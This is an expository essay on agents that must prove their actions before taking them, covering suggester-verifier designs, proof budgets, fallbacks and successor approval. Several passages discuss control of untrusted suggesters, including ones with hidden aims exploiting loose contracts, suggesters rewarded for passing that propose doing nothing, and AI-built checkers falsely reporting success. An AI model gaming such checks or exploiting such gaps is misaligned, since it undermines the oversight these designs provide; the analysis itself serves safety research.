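# Whether Proof Requirements Bias Agents Toward Simple, Predictable or Low-Impact Actions

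## How an agent that must prove its actions works

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Some proposed agents have two parts. A powerful but not fully trusted component searches for an action worth taking, and a small trusted component allows the action only if it comes with a valid formal proof. A formal proof is a derivation in a fixed logical language, and a computer can check each step mechanically. The proof must establish a fixed statement about the action, for instance that it does at least as well as some default. This requirement rules out some bad actions. It may also bias the agent toward actions whose effects are easy to reason about, which could be useful caution or simply a loss of good actions.

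This arrangement is attractive because finding a proof can take an enormous search while checking one is routine, so the untrusted component does the hard work. In Necula's proof-carrying code (1997), a program arrives with a proof of its safety, which the recipient checks before running the program. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) extended the idea to a program that rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. From 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, developed theory about agents of this kind. In *New report*, its 2015 announcement of a survey of that work, MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

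Some theorists have since moved to other models. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility instead of proving things. Others have revived the proof requirement as an engineering technique. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a framework, with code in the proof language Lean, in which an AI agent must attach a proof to every tool call. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that systems able to modify themselves should supply a proof with each modification.

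### The suggester and the verifier

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives the clearest statement of the design, called the suggester-verifier architecture. The agent makes one observation, o, and takes one action, a. A function EU assigns each pair (o, a) a number between 0 and 1, the expected utility of taking a after observing o. This is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. EU contains essentially the agent's whole model of its environment. The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory, so that proofs can refer to it, and EU never has to be calculated for a particular pair. An action includes the state in which the agent leaves itself, so rewriting its own code counts as an action.

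The agent then works as follows.

1. It observes o.
2. The suggester, a deterministic program, returns either an error value or an action a together with a purported proof in a formal theory T. T might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.
3. The verifier checks whether the purported proof is a valid derivation, in T, of one particular sentence about a. Fallenstein and Soares follow Schmidhuber in calling this sentence the target theorem.
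4. If the proof is valid, the agent takes a. Otherwise it takes fallback(o), the action that a default policy, the fallback, prescribes for that observation.

The rule that the agent takes a suggested action only with a valid proof of the target theorem is the proof test. In this design the target theorem reads:

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

The left side is the expected utility of the suggested action and the right side is that of the default action, both given what the agent has observed. The default action can be to do nothing.

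Suppose the agent runs a greenhouse and receives a forecast of frost. The fallback leaves every setting alone, which has an expected utility of 0.6 because some seedlings will die. The suggester proposes running the heater from midnight, which has an expected utility of 0.8. The proof only has to establish which utility is higher, without computing either one, as Schmidhuber points out for self-rewrites. For example, it could show that the saved seedlings are worth more than the fuel at any temperature the forecast allows.

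If T is sound, meaning that every sentence it proves is true, then the agent's action, sv(o), has expected utility at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes either the fallback action or a suggested one. If it takes the fallback, sv(o) and fallback(o) are the same action and have the same expected utility. If it takes a suggested action, T proves that EU(o, sv(o)) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)), and this inequality is true because T is sound.

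The guarantee holds however the suggester works, even if it is malicious, although a malicious suggester could withhold good proofs and make the agent use its fallback more often than necessary. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) shows similarly that a controller taking proposals from an untrusted source applies only feasible steps, whatever the source. That controller also verifies the substitute action it uses after rejecting a proposal, whereas the design of Fallenstein and Soares requires no proof for the fallback. Their design guarantees only that the agent does no worse than its fallback, so the agent may still do terribly if the fallback is terrible.

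The guarantee also depends on the definition of EU, the soundness of T and the correctness of the verifier's code, and a checker can fail without anybody noticing. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports on AI agents that built checkers for the output of automated solvers. One validator reported full success even though it interpreted the formulas in a way that allowed a spurious proof. One comparison test compared no files because the file names were wrong. The project removed the agents' code, tests and reports from what a user must trust, but users still had to trust proof kernels, compilers, a few parsers and the specifications themselves. The trusted part of a real system may therefore be small, but it is much more than one short program.

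The target theorem requires only that an action be at least as good as the fallback, so a tie, a slight improvement and a large one all qualify. Schmidhuber's original target theorem had a strict ">", which would exclude ties. He offered "≥" as a relaxed alternative, under which the machine changes itself once it has proved that the change makes nothing worse.

### Three things an agent might have to prove

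A designer can require proof of something other than an improvement on the fallback. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle* (2013), studied agents that must prove that an action achieves a goal. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) simplifies their set-up to a machine that reasons within a formal system and may perform a certain action once it has verified a certain sentence. In the goal version, the sentence is roughly "if the agent takes the action, the goal is achieved". One variant also allows actions that provably change nothing important.

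A third kind of target theorem says only that the action breaks no rule. The framework of Ciliberto and colleagues is a current case. The parties to a contract agree on a set of constraints, C, and supply a model, D, of each tool the agent may call. If the system is in state s and the agent calls a tool with input i, then D(i, s, s′) says that state s′ may occur at some point during the call. The core of what the agent must prove is:

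for every state s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′)

In words, every state that the model allows during the call satisfies the constraints. The agent sees only part of the current state, so the proof has to cover every starting state that satisfies the constraints and fits what the agent can see. A second clause requires that D allow at least one state. Without it, a call that the model did not cover at all would pass, because there would be no modelled state in which it could violate the constraints.

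The running example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a trip for a family. Under its contract, it may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the designated consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the proof fails because no rating is on record. When a proof fails, the action doesn't run, and the agent gets an error message and can try something else. It asks for a rating of the Belvedere twice and gets a 5 both times. The Hotel Aurora then gets an 8, and the agent books it for 900 euros. The contract also contains a goal like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, since the agency is paid only on proof that the hotels are booked and the visa granted.

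A small example shows how the three statements differ. Someone has to send a parcel that should arrive by Friday. Ordinary post, the fallback, gets it there in time with probability 0.8, and a courier with probability 0.95 for a trivial extra cost. "The courier does at least as well as the post" follows from those figures. "If I use the courier, the parcel arrives by Friday" cannot be proved, because it is false one time in twenty. "Using the courier keeps spending under 30 euros" is easy to prove, but so is the same statement about throwing the parcel away.

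The goal statement and the safety statement both cover every outcome the model allows, so a single bad outcome, however improbable, makes the proof impossible. Because the comparison averages over outcomes, an action can pass it despite a bad one, but the axioms must supply probabilities or at least bounds on them. An action with widely varying results can therefore pass the comparison easily even when neither of the other two statements can be proved for it. This difference comes from the logical form of the statements, so a proof-based agent's bias will depend a good deal on which one its designers chose.

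### Why a good action may have no usable proof

A sound theory proves only true sentences, but it may not prove all of them. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent theory with a mechanically checkable list of axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that it leaves some true sentences unproved. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must therefore ignore any self-improvement whose effectiveness it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. One can construct environments in which the machine never proves a target theorem. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, makes the same distinction for an agent that creates a successor. Many possible successors are unsafe, and only some of the safe ones are provably safe.

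A greenhouse controller is unlikely to encounter a Gödel sentence. Missing axioms are a far more common problem. If the definition of EU omits how much fuel the heater burns, then no proof about the cost of heating exists, even if the answer is obvious to the gardener. Schmidhuber allows for this too when he mentions a lack of sufficiently powerful axioms.

Even when a proof exists, it may be too long to find or write out. Weaver describes a machine that can easily prove that a proof of the needed sentence exists, and can even specify an algorithm that would generate it, but the proof itself is astronomically long. The machine cannot act on this knowledge because Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving, in general, that whatever it proves is true (the "Löbian obstacle" of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's title). Weaver notes that a designer could fix this particular case by letting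 the machine act on a proof that a proof exists, but he then gives cases where that fix is not enough.

Every real agent has a proof budget, a limit on the time and memory it can spend on finding and checking a proof. In practice, this budget probably rules out more than Gödel's incompleteness theorem does. Schmidhuber says that a realistic machine gains nothing from improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove within its time and space limits. His proof searcher runs programs that generate proofs and gives each program a share of the search time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the language has K instructions, a program of l instructions gets a share of K^(−l). In a language with ten instructions, the search therefore takes about ten times as long if the shortest program that yields the required proof is one instruction longer. The length of the proof matters less,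 since a short program can print a very long proof.

Proof budgets are growing fast. The AI agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 44,653 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle, and Ciliberto and colleagues count on AI provers to make proofs easy enough to produce that one can be required for every tool call. Better provers make long proofs feasible, but they don't supply the missing fuel axiom.

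The agent takes the fallback whenever the verifier receives no valid proof, whether the target theorem is false, true but unprovable, or provable only at a length that exceeds any budget. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an action is bad, though the evidence is stronger when the suggester is better at finding proofs that exist.

### Simple, predictable and low-impact actions

It is tempting to go straight from "easy to prove things about" to "cautious". That step runs together three properties which need separate names.

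A simple action is one with a short description or a short proof. These can differ, since "run this ten-line program until it stops" is a short instruction, but it may be very hard to prove that the program ever stops. A predictable action is one whose outcome the theory can confine to a narrow range. Predictability therefore depends on both the theory and the quantity being predicted. For example, the temperature of a cup of coffee is predictable, but the pattern that milk makes in it is not. A low-impact action changes little in the world compared with a stated baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

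Simplicity, predictability and low impact don't always go together. Flipping a switch that blacks out a city is simple and predictable, but its impact is enormous. Tossing a coin to decide who washes the dishes is simple and low-impact, but the agent is unlikely to have a theory that predicts how the coin will land. When a watchmaker takes a watch apart, cleans it and puts it back together, the procedure is long and intricate, but the result is predictable and low-impact because the watch runs as it did before.

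The target theorem of Fallenstein and Soares does not refer to the size of a change. Suppose flipping a switch would black out a city, and EU is slightly higher for a dark city than for a lit one, perhaps because someone defined utility as the number of stars visible from the observatory. The proof that flipping the switch beats doing nothing then takes a few lines, and the verifier will accept it. A safety rule would stop the action only if it included a constraint about the power supply. Any connection between provability and low impact must therefore come from something else, such as the fallback or the limits of the model.

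### What "bias" means

A proof-based agent is biased, in the sense relevant here, if it is more likely to take whichever of two equally good actions is easier to prove things about. Two actions are equally good if they have the same true expected utility, whether or not anyone can prove it. An agent that prefers a provable action because that action is better is therefore not biased.

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, each with an expected utility of 0.8, and a fallback with an expected utility of 0.6. The shortest proof that the first action beats the fallback has a million steps, and the shortest proof for the second has 10^30. If the agent can handle proofs of at most 10^12 steps, only the first action can pass the proof test. This does no harm when the two actions are equally good, but the test would also exclude the second action if its expected utility were 0.95, and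 the agent would then miss the better option. If the agent could handle both proofs, the test would admit both actions, and any remaining bias would have to come from the rule for choosing between them.

The definition leaves open whether the favoured actions are simple, predictable or low-impact. Schmidhuber comes closest to a direct claim when he remarks that the usefulness of limited rewrites may often be easier to prove than that of total rewrites. He gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8.00 in the evening, when the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can easily prove that setting off now beats staying at home and going hungry, so it makes that one small change to its plans and leaves the rest for later.

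This is plausible, but it is supported only by an example and a "may often", not by a theorem. Schmidhuber's paper also contains cases that suggest the opposite. In an environment where pressing a lever forever earns the greatest reward, a short proof can show that the machine should abandon its problem solver's elaborate set-up phase and start pressing. Where the task is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. That is about as drastic as a self-modification can be, but the proof is easy because the environment is so simple.

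## How the proof test changes the choice of action

An easy proof affects the agent's behaviour only if the agent acts on it, and usually more than one action could pass the proof test. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the suggester chooses among these actions, because the verifier sees only the action the suggester submits. The notation, the three selection rules and the results about them below were developed for this report, although two of the rules have published counterparts.

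### Value, provable bound and shortfall

Let V(a) be the true expected value of an action a, counted as a gain over the fallback, so that the fallback itself has V = 0. The provable lower bound, L(a), is the highest number x for which the theory can prove V(a) ≥ x within the proof budget. The shortfall is the difference between the two:

g(a) = V(a) − L(a)

If the theory is sound, L(a) never exceeds V(a), so the shortfall is never negative. Because all values count from the fallback, an action passes the proof test exactly when L(a) ≥ 0, which is the same condition as g(a) ≤ V(a). A large improvement can therefore pass despite a loose proof, whereas a small one needs a tight proof. An action worth 10 passes with any shortfall up to 10, but an action worth 1 fails as soon as its shortfall exceeds 1. (Counting from the fallback also means that ignorance about the fallback enters every action's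 shortfall.)

L is a bound on an average, so a small shortfall doesn't mean a small risk. Suppose a lift breaks down on one trip in ten and the axioms include that frequency. Then L can equal V, even though any particular trip may go badly. If a second lift breaks down just as often but the theory has no figures for it, V is the same and L is much lower. The shortfall measures what the theory leaves out or what can't be derived from it in time.

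### Three selection rules

Given several candidate actions, an agent could choose in any of these ways:

- Best passing action: maximise V(a) among the actions with L(a) ≥ 0.
- Highest bound: maximise L(a), which is V(a) − g(a).
- First proof: take the first action for which a proof of the target theorem turns up.

Here is an example constructed for this text. A hospital robot must deliver medicine and has five options.

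| Action | V | L | g | Proof that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (the fallback) | 0 | 0 | 0 | not needed |
| Cross the busy ward | 10 | −20 | 30 | none |
| Take the long empty corridor | 6 | 2 | 4 | 300 steps |
| Lock the ward doors, then cross | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 200 steps |
| Move to the next doorway | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 steps |

Crossing the ward is best on average because people nearly always step aside. But the robot's theory has no axioms about how people walk, so the robot cannot rule out frequent collisions. The corridor is slower, and the robot cannot rule out some long delays there. Locking the doors keeps people out of the robot's way and makes the crossing almost fully predictable, but it keeps nurses from their patients for a while. Moving to the doorway brings the medicine slightly closer.

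Without a proof test, the robot crosses the ward. With the test, its action depends on the selection rule, and each alternative has a lower expected value than crossing the ward. The robot takes the corridor under the best-passing rule, losing 4 units, locks the doors under the highest-bound rule, losing 6, and moves to the doorway under the first-proof rule, losing 9.

Under the best-passing rule, the shortfall affects only whether an action passes, so a second corridor with V = 6 and no shortfall would be exactly as attractive as the first. However, applying the rule requires knowing V. The suggester can estimate V from experience or simulation, but no proof backs the estimate, and the verifier cannot check that the suggester proposed the best action that passes.

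The highest-bound rule avoids this difficulty because it uses only proved numbers, but it lets every unit of shortfall cancel a unit of value. Locking the doors is worth 2 less than the corridor, but its shortfall is 3.5 smaller, so the rule selects it. Locking the doors is also the most disruptive of the actions that pass, so a preference for predictable actions can work against low impact. The rule can penalise ambition even when nothing dangerous is at stake. Suppose a chess win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. An attack that wins four times in five and otherwise loses has V = 0.8, but L = 0 if the player cannot calculate it to the end. A forced draw has V = L = 0.5, so a player following the rule takes the draw.

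The loss under this rule has a limit. Let a* be the truly best action and b the action that the agent takes. Since the agent chose b, L(b) ≥ L(a*), which means V(b) − g(b) ≥ V(a*) − g(a*). Rearranging gives:

V(a*) − V(b) ≤ g(a*) − g(b)

The agent's loss is at most the best action's shortfall minus the shortfall of the action it takes. For the ward and the locked doors, this limit is 29.5, well above the actual loss of 6, so the limit is informative only when the best action is fairly well understood.

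*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXItl, which follows the highest-bound rule. The agent considers all programs up to a certain length and keeps only those with a sufficiently short proof that they never overestimate their future reward. In every cycle, each remaining program has a fixed amount of computing time to output an action and a rating, which is its estimate of that reward. A program that runs out of time receives a rating of zero. The agent takes the action with the highest rating. Each rating is therefore a proved lower bound on expected reward, calculated under the agent's built-in assumptions about possible environments.

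Hutter acknowledges the resulting bias. AIXItl is superior only to programs that justify their outputs with high ratings, and some programs might find good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify them. Hutter doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, finding a good action is ever completely separate from justifying it. This is reasonable, since a program that reliably finds good actions presumably exploits some regularity. But turning a justification into a proved value may take unreasonably long, as Hutter also grants, and the highest-bound rule depends only on the proved value.

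### Acting on the first proof

Under the first-proof rule, the agent ignores how far an action's value exceeds the pass mark. If the search goes through proofs from shortest to longest, the robot finds the ten-step proof first and moves to the doorway. It would do the same if the corridor were worth 600 instead of 6. The robot's choice therefore depends on the order of the search, which need not follow the length of the written proof.

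An agent that acts on the first proof it finds will tend to repeat the kinds of action for which somebody has already done the mathematics, because reusing earlier proofs saves a great deal of work. Schmidhuber's proof searcher favours short programs that generate proofs, and one optional extension also favours programs that have worked before. Once the extended searcher has proved one target theorem, it spends half of its search time on candidates that begin with the most recently successful program. Ciliberto and colleagues propose something similar for tool calls. A module for making payments could come with a ready-made lemma about the maximum charge, which an agent could reuse in many proofs. The resulting bias toward familiar actions is separate from any bias toward simple or low-impact ones, since familiar actions need not be either.

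Schmidhuber's Gödel machine acts as soon as it finds a proof, but Schmidhuber denies that it is greedy. Its target theorem compares making a change now with leaving the program as it is, which includes continuing to search. The proof must therefore show that the change is worth more than waiting for whatever the search would produce later. If the hospital robot had to meet this standard and could expect to find the corridor proof soon, moving to the doorway would no longer pass, because waiting would be worth nearly 6. By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the theory is consistent, any change the machine makes is better than continuing to search for an alternative.

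This removes the preference for early proofs by making the proofs much harder. The machine now has to reason about its own future searches, and Fallenstein and Soares argue that it could not prove any action strictly better than this kind of fallback. A robot that only has to prove an action better than standing still can find proofs easily, but it may settle for the doorway.

### When the bias vanishes

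An agent using the best-passing rule takes the best action if that action passes, however hard the other actions are to analyse. The robot would cross the ward as soon as the ward's bound reached zero, even with a shortfall of 10.

The highest-bound rule is stricter because it compares each action's bound with the others. If the ward's bound rose from −20 to 3, the robot would still lock the doors, because the bound for locking them is 3.5. The bias disappears if the best action has no shortfall, since its bound then equals its value and no other action's bound can exceed that. It also disappears if every action has the same shortfall, because subtracting the same number from every value leaves their order unchanged.

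Even if all the active options had the same shortfall, the test would still be biased toward the fallback, which needs no proof. Suppose the four active options each had a shortfall of 7. Crossing the ward would have a bound of 3 and the other three would have negative bounds, so the robot would cross the ward under either of these rules. If each shortfall were 11, none of the four would pass and the robot would wait, although all four are better than waiting.

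Equal shortfalls make no difference under the first-proof rule. The agent compares each action only with a simple fallback, so it reliably takes the best action only if it finds that action's proof first.

### What a larger proof budget does

Suppose each proof in the hospital example is the shortest that lets its action pass, and that it already gives the bounds in the table. The robot's choice then depends on the budget as follows.

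| Budget in proof steps | Best passing action | Highest bound | First proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 199 | doorway | doorway | doorway |
| 200 to 299 | locked doors | locked doors | doorway |
| 300 or more | corridor | locked doors | doorway |

A larger budget never invalidates an old proof, so each L(a) can only rise or stay the same. Under the best-passing rule, the set of permitted actions can only grow, so the agent's choice never gets worse as long as the suggester knows the true values. Under the first-proof rule, once the budget is large enough to find one proof, increasing it doesn't change the agent's choice unless it also changes the order of the search.

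Under the highest-bound rule, the guaranteed value rises with the budget, but the true value can fall. Suppose the proof about the locked doors took 400 steps instead of 200. With a budget of 300, the robot would take the corridor, which is worth 6. With a budget of 400, it would find the better guarantee and lock the doors, which is worth only 4. Better proofs about a mediocre action can make the agent choose it over a good one, until the agent can prove a high enough bound on the good action.

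Schmidhuber's machine has to ignore gains that its axioms cannot establish, however long it searches. Hutter, by contrast, expects the behaviour of AIXItl to converge "in some sense" to that of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power as the limits on proof length, program length and time all grow. More computation helps AIXItl because its expected reward has a purely mathematical definition, and a known procedure approaches the best achievable value from below. A program can stop that procedure at any point and report the figure reached so far, which is provably not an overestimate. The hospital robot has no such procedure for the ward, because its theory contains nothing about pedestrians. Longer proofs still require much more computation in AIXItl, since its setup examines every possible string of the permitted length and each additional bit roughly doubles the work.

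*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states that when an agent must attach a proof of safety to each action, the verifier stays fast, but the agent cannot take legitimate, safe actions whose proofs exceed the allowed complexity. The paper treats the loss of these actions as one of several sacrifices that designers make to contain a general AI. For instance, a monitor written in a restricted language rules out decisions that the language cannot express, and a short planning horizon prevents the agent from considering long-term consequences.

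The claim about blocked actions is sound and follows directly from having a limit on proofs. But it does not establish how many good actions the agent loses or which of the remaining ones it will choose. The paper's main theorems concern a harder task, in which a verifier must give the right verdict on every system. An agent under a proof test only needs one good action that it can prove something about, and it may design the action with the proof in mind. Designing it this way gets around those theorems, but it is also how the bias arises.

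No general algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute (Rice's theorem), which might suggest that only trivial improvements are provable. Schmidhuber replies that many results that scientists find far from trivial are "trivial" in the theorem's technical sense, and that a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing interesting is provable, but finiteness does not make proofs short. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, where the rules leave nothing out and a correct move always exists, but no computer could work through the roughly 10^44 positions. The value that can be proved for a strong move can therefore fall far short of its actual value under any realistic amount of computation.

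A longer search can be a disadvantage in a changing world. In the framework of Ciliberto and colleagues, a proof refers to what the agent saw at a particular moment, and the situation may change before the call runs. The agent can ask for a longer window, but its proof must then cover every state the model allows within that window. A proof about the busy ward that must hold for one second has to cover only the places people could step in that second. If it must hold for a minute, people could be almost anywhere. So L rises with the budget only if the statement to be proved stays the same, and a slow prover may have to prove a harder statement.

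An agent that cannot prove an action safe can sometimes gather more evidence first. *SafeCommit* (2026), a framework for AI agents that act on stored information, lets an agent act only if the action is safe in every one of a calibrated set of plausible worlds. Otherwise the agent gathers evidence about the worlds in which the action would be unsafe, or it returns a conservative fallback. The hospital robot could look through the window in the ward door. If the ward turned out to be empty, a short proof might show that crossing it is safe, with no increase in the budget. The travel agent in the framework of Ciliberto and colleagues does much the same when it asks for a hotel's rating before booking. This remedy helps only with dangers that the set of worlds includes. A robot that has never considered that a patient might be lying on the floor will not look for one, and *SafeCommit* acknowledges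 that its own guarantee also depends on the set of worlds.

### A suggester trained to pass the test

The suggester described so far follows a rule. If developers instead train a suggester by trial and error, it will learn whatever earns it reward, and the proof test will become part of what it learns.

Let q(a) be the probability that the suggester produces a valid proof for action a within the budget. If it fails, the agent uses the fallback, which is worth 0. When the reward is the value that the agent actually obtains, and the suggester has one attempt, proposing a earns on average:

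q(a) · V(a) + (1 − q(a)) · 0 = q(a) · V(a)

The suggester therefore learns to maximise an action's value multiplied by its chance of passing. Suppose it finds a proof with probability 0.4 for the corridor, 0.7 for the locked doors and 0.99 for the doorway. The products are 2.4, 2.8 and 0.99, so it proposes locking the doors. If the first two probabilities rise to 0.8 and 0.9, the products become 4.8 and 3.6, and it switches to the corridor. Under this rule, halving the chance of a proof cancels a doubling of the value. As the suggester gets better at finding proofs, its choices approach those of the best-passing rule.

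Being able to try again has a similar effect. If a rejected proposal carries no penalty, the suggester should start with the most valuable action that has any chance of passing, then try less valuable ones in order. If the original success rates hold and the attempts are independent, trying the corridor, then the doors, then the doorway yields about 4.3 on average, compared with 2.8 for a single attempt. The framework of Ciliberto and colleagues allows such retries, which should weaken the bias wherever they take few resources and the task is not urgent.

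The result is much worse if developers reward the suggester only for passing. It then maximises q(a) alone, so the doorway scores higher than the corridor. Waiting scores higher still, because ties pass and the suggester can propose the fallback itself, with a one-line proof that the fallback is at least as good as itself. Requiring a strict inequality would prevent this, but a tiny improvement would still receive the same reward as a large one. For evaluation, Ciliberto and colleagues want completed tasks reported together with violations and rejected calls, so that rejecting everything cannot count as success. The same concern applies to training rewards.

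The bias may also reinforce itself during training. A suggester that mostly proposes locked doors gets practice at proofs about locked doors but doesn't improve at proofs about corridors. Occasionally rewarding it for proofs about difficult actions, whether or not the agent takes those actions, might counteract this. The argument is speculative, and the size of the effect would depend on how well proof skills carry over from one kind of action to another.

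### A suggester with aims of its own

A suggester may also care about something other than V. It will then pick its favourite among the actions it can prove acceptable, and the proof test guarantees only that V(a) ≥ 0. The robot might take the corridor, lock the doors or stop at the doorway, depending on what the suggester wants.

Fallenstein and Soares divide the work this way too. They borrow a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The fallback and the proof test are meant to make the AI almost certainly not destructive. To make it probably beneficial, the designers must choose a suggester that they have reason to hope will find a better action than the fallback, even though they don't fully trust it.

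The contract sets only a minimum standard, so the travel agency's agent does not have to book the best hotel. If the hotel that pays a commission had scored 7, the agent could have booked it under the contract and ignored a better one. A badly written contract gives an agent even more freedom. Ciliberto and colleagues describe one that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still produce a useless trip.

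A larger proof budget can help or hurt with such a suggester, because every new proof gives it another option. Suppose its goal is to photograph a storeroom, and proving that a detour past the storeroom is no worse than waiting takes 5,000 steps. With a budget of 300 steps, it might choose the corridor, which is worth 6 to the hospital, but with a budget of 5,000 it takes the detour, which may be worth nothing.

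One remedy is to raise the pass mark. If the hospital demands a proof that V(a) ≥ 3, only locking the doors passes, and even a hostile suggester must either deliver at least 3 or let the robot wait. The robot can then no longer take the corridor, although it is the better action. As the pass mark rises toward the highest provable bound, every selection rule ends up giving the same choice as the highest-bound rule. A hospital should therefore keep the pass mark low if it trusts its suggester, so that the suggester can choose the corridor. If it doesn't, it may reasonably accept the bias toward predictable actions, since a proved bound is the only part of the advice it can rely on.

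Another remedy is to make programs compete. AIXItl takes the action with the highest proved rating, so a program with other aims can win only by proving that it will deliver more than its rivals can prove they will. This protects the agent better than a single suggester and a fixed pass mark would. But Hutter points out that a program may steer the environment in a direction for which it is specialised, which may make it hard for other programs to take over. He compares this to chess, where replacing a player is usually difficult in the middle of a game and advantageous once it is over.

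## How the default action shapes what can be proved

The hospital robot's fallback was to wait, and waiting had a value of zero because all other values in the example were measured relative to it. But the fallback is not a neutral reference point. Every target theorem compares an action's value with the fallback's, so when too little can be proved about the fallback, an action can be blocked even if its own value can be proved exactly.

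Fallenstein and Soares propose "do nothing" as the initial default policy. They argue that designers may be unable to write down a default policy that solves the world's most pressing problems, but that doing nothing is "at least unlikely to destroy the world". The agent then does nothing whenever the suggester returns an error or an invalid proof. If the suggester finds a valid proof one time in fifty, the agent does nothing the other forty-nine times, even if the suggested actions were good.

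Whether doing nothing is a cautious default depends on what the agent already controls. A robot in a corridor can usually stop safely, but an autopilot cannot safely stop sending commands during a landing. "Do nothing" also needs an exact definition. On a frosty night, it matters whether a heater controller that does nothing switches the heater off or leaves it at its last setting.

### Shared unknowns cancel

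Suppose the greenhouse from the first example now holds seedlings of an unfamiliar variety. The fallback is to leave them alone, which has an expected value of x. The true figure is 50, but the theory T can prove only that x lies between 0 and 100. The suggester considers two proposals:

- Keep the seedlings and turn off a lamp that nobody uses, which is worth x + 1.
- Sell the seedlings today at a fixed price, which is worth exactly 80.

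The lamp proposal passes because x + 1 ≥ x for every x. The sale fails because it requires a proof that 80 ≥ x, and T cannot rule out x = 100. The proof test therefore rejects a fully predictable action that would gain 30 and accepts one that gains 1, even though T barely constrains the total value of the second. In the notation of the previous section, the lamp proposal has V = L = 1 and no shortfall. The sale has V = 30 and L = −20, and its shortfall of 50 arises entirely because T does not determine the fallback's value.

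As with the lifts, ordinary randomness would not stop the sale from passing. If T contained a probability for each possible crop, it could prove that the average is 50.

The suggester could try a compromise, selling a fraction s of the seedlings and also turning off the lamp. The gain over the fallback is then:

s(80 − x) + 1

In the worst case, x = 100, this equals 1 − 20s, which is negative when s exceeds 0.05. So the agent can sell at most a twentieth of the seedlings, for a true gain of 2.5, although selling them all would gain 31. When the theory proves less about the fallback, the agent has to stay closer to it.

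This links provability to low impact, because when the fallback is to do nothing, an action that shares most of its unknowns with the fallback will often change little. But the action and the fallback need to match only in the values that the theory cannot determine. Demolishing an empty shed next door, for a certain gain of 1 and with no effect on the seedlings, passes as easily as turning off the lamp. Opening the greenhouse door for a minute might change how a mould spreads in ways that T cannot predict. The unknown values on the two sides are then no longer the same x, so this tiny intervention fails.

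The result also reverses if the designers choose a different fallback. Suppose the greenhouse has a standing order to sell the seedlings at 50:

| Proposal | True value | Fallback: keep the seedlings | Fallback: sell at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them, lamp off | 51 | passes | fails |
| Sell at 80 | 80 | fails | passes |

Under the standing order, T can prove the fallback's exact value, but it can prove only that keeping the seedlings and turning off the lamp is worth at least 1. The proof requirement therefore favours predictable actions when the fallback is well understood, and actions that copy the fallback when it is not. The fallback can also be drastic. If it were an emergency shutdown of a factory, and the theory could not determine the cost, the proposals easiest to prove acceptable would be variations on the shutdown.

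### Successors that use the same proof system

An agent's own future behaviour is often among the things it cannot predict. In Fallenstein and Soares's design an action can install a successor, with a suggester, a verifier and a fallback of its own. Their argument that installing it is at least as good as the old fallback has three parts:

1. T describes what follows the action, including the probability of each next observation and the expected utility of the successor's response.
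2. T proves that if the successor simply followed its own fallback, the result would be at least as good as under the old fallback.
3. T proves that whatever the successor actually does is at least as good as the successor's fallback.

Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the third part if the successor also reasons in T. The successor departs from its fallback only when it has a proof that the departure is no worse, but concluding that the departure is in fact no worse requires T to trust its own proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system that trusts itself about a statement can immediately prove that statement, so it can trust itself only about statements it can already prove. Here T would already have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make that fallback the worst of all policies.

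Adding an axiom that whatever T proves is true does not help. Applied to the statement 0 = 1, the axiom implies that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, the agent must refuse a successor that uses the same proof system as the agent, even if the successor is safe and better, unless it can find another argument for accepting it.

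The proof requirement biases the agent toward successors that are easier to understand than itself. The agent can still approve a fixed timetable for a heater, since it can work out every response in advance. It can also approve a successor with a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares describe a ladder that starts with ordinary set theory, T₀, where each higher theory adds the axiom that the one below is trustworthy. An agent that starts with T₇ can hand over to a successor that uses T₆, but after seven such rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Weaver considers a different restriction, under which the successor may prove theorems but may not act. Such a successor would be literally low-impact, and the agent could impose the restriction by limiting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

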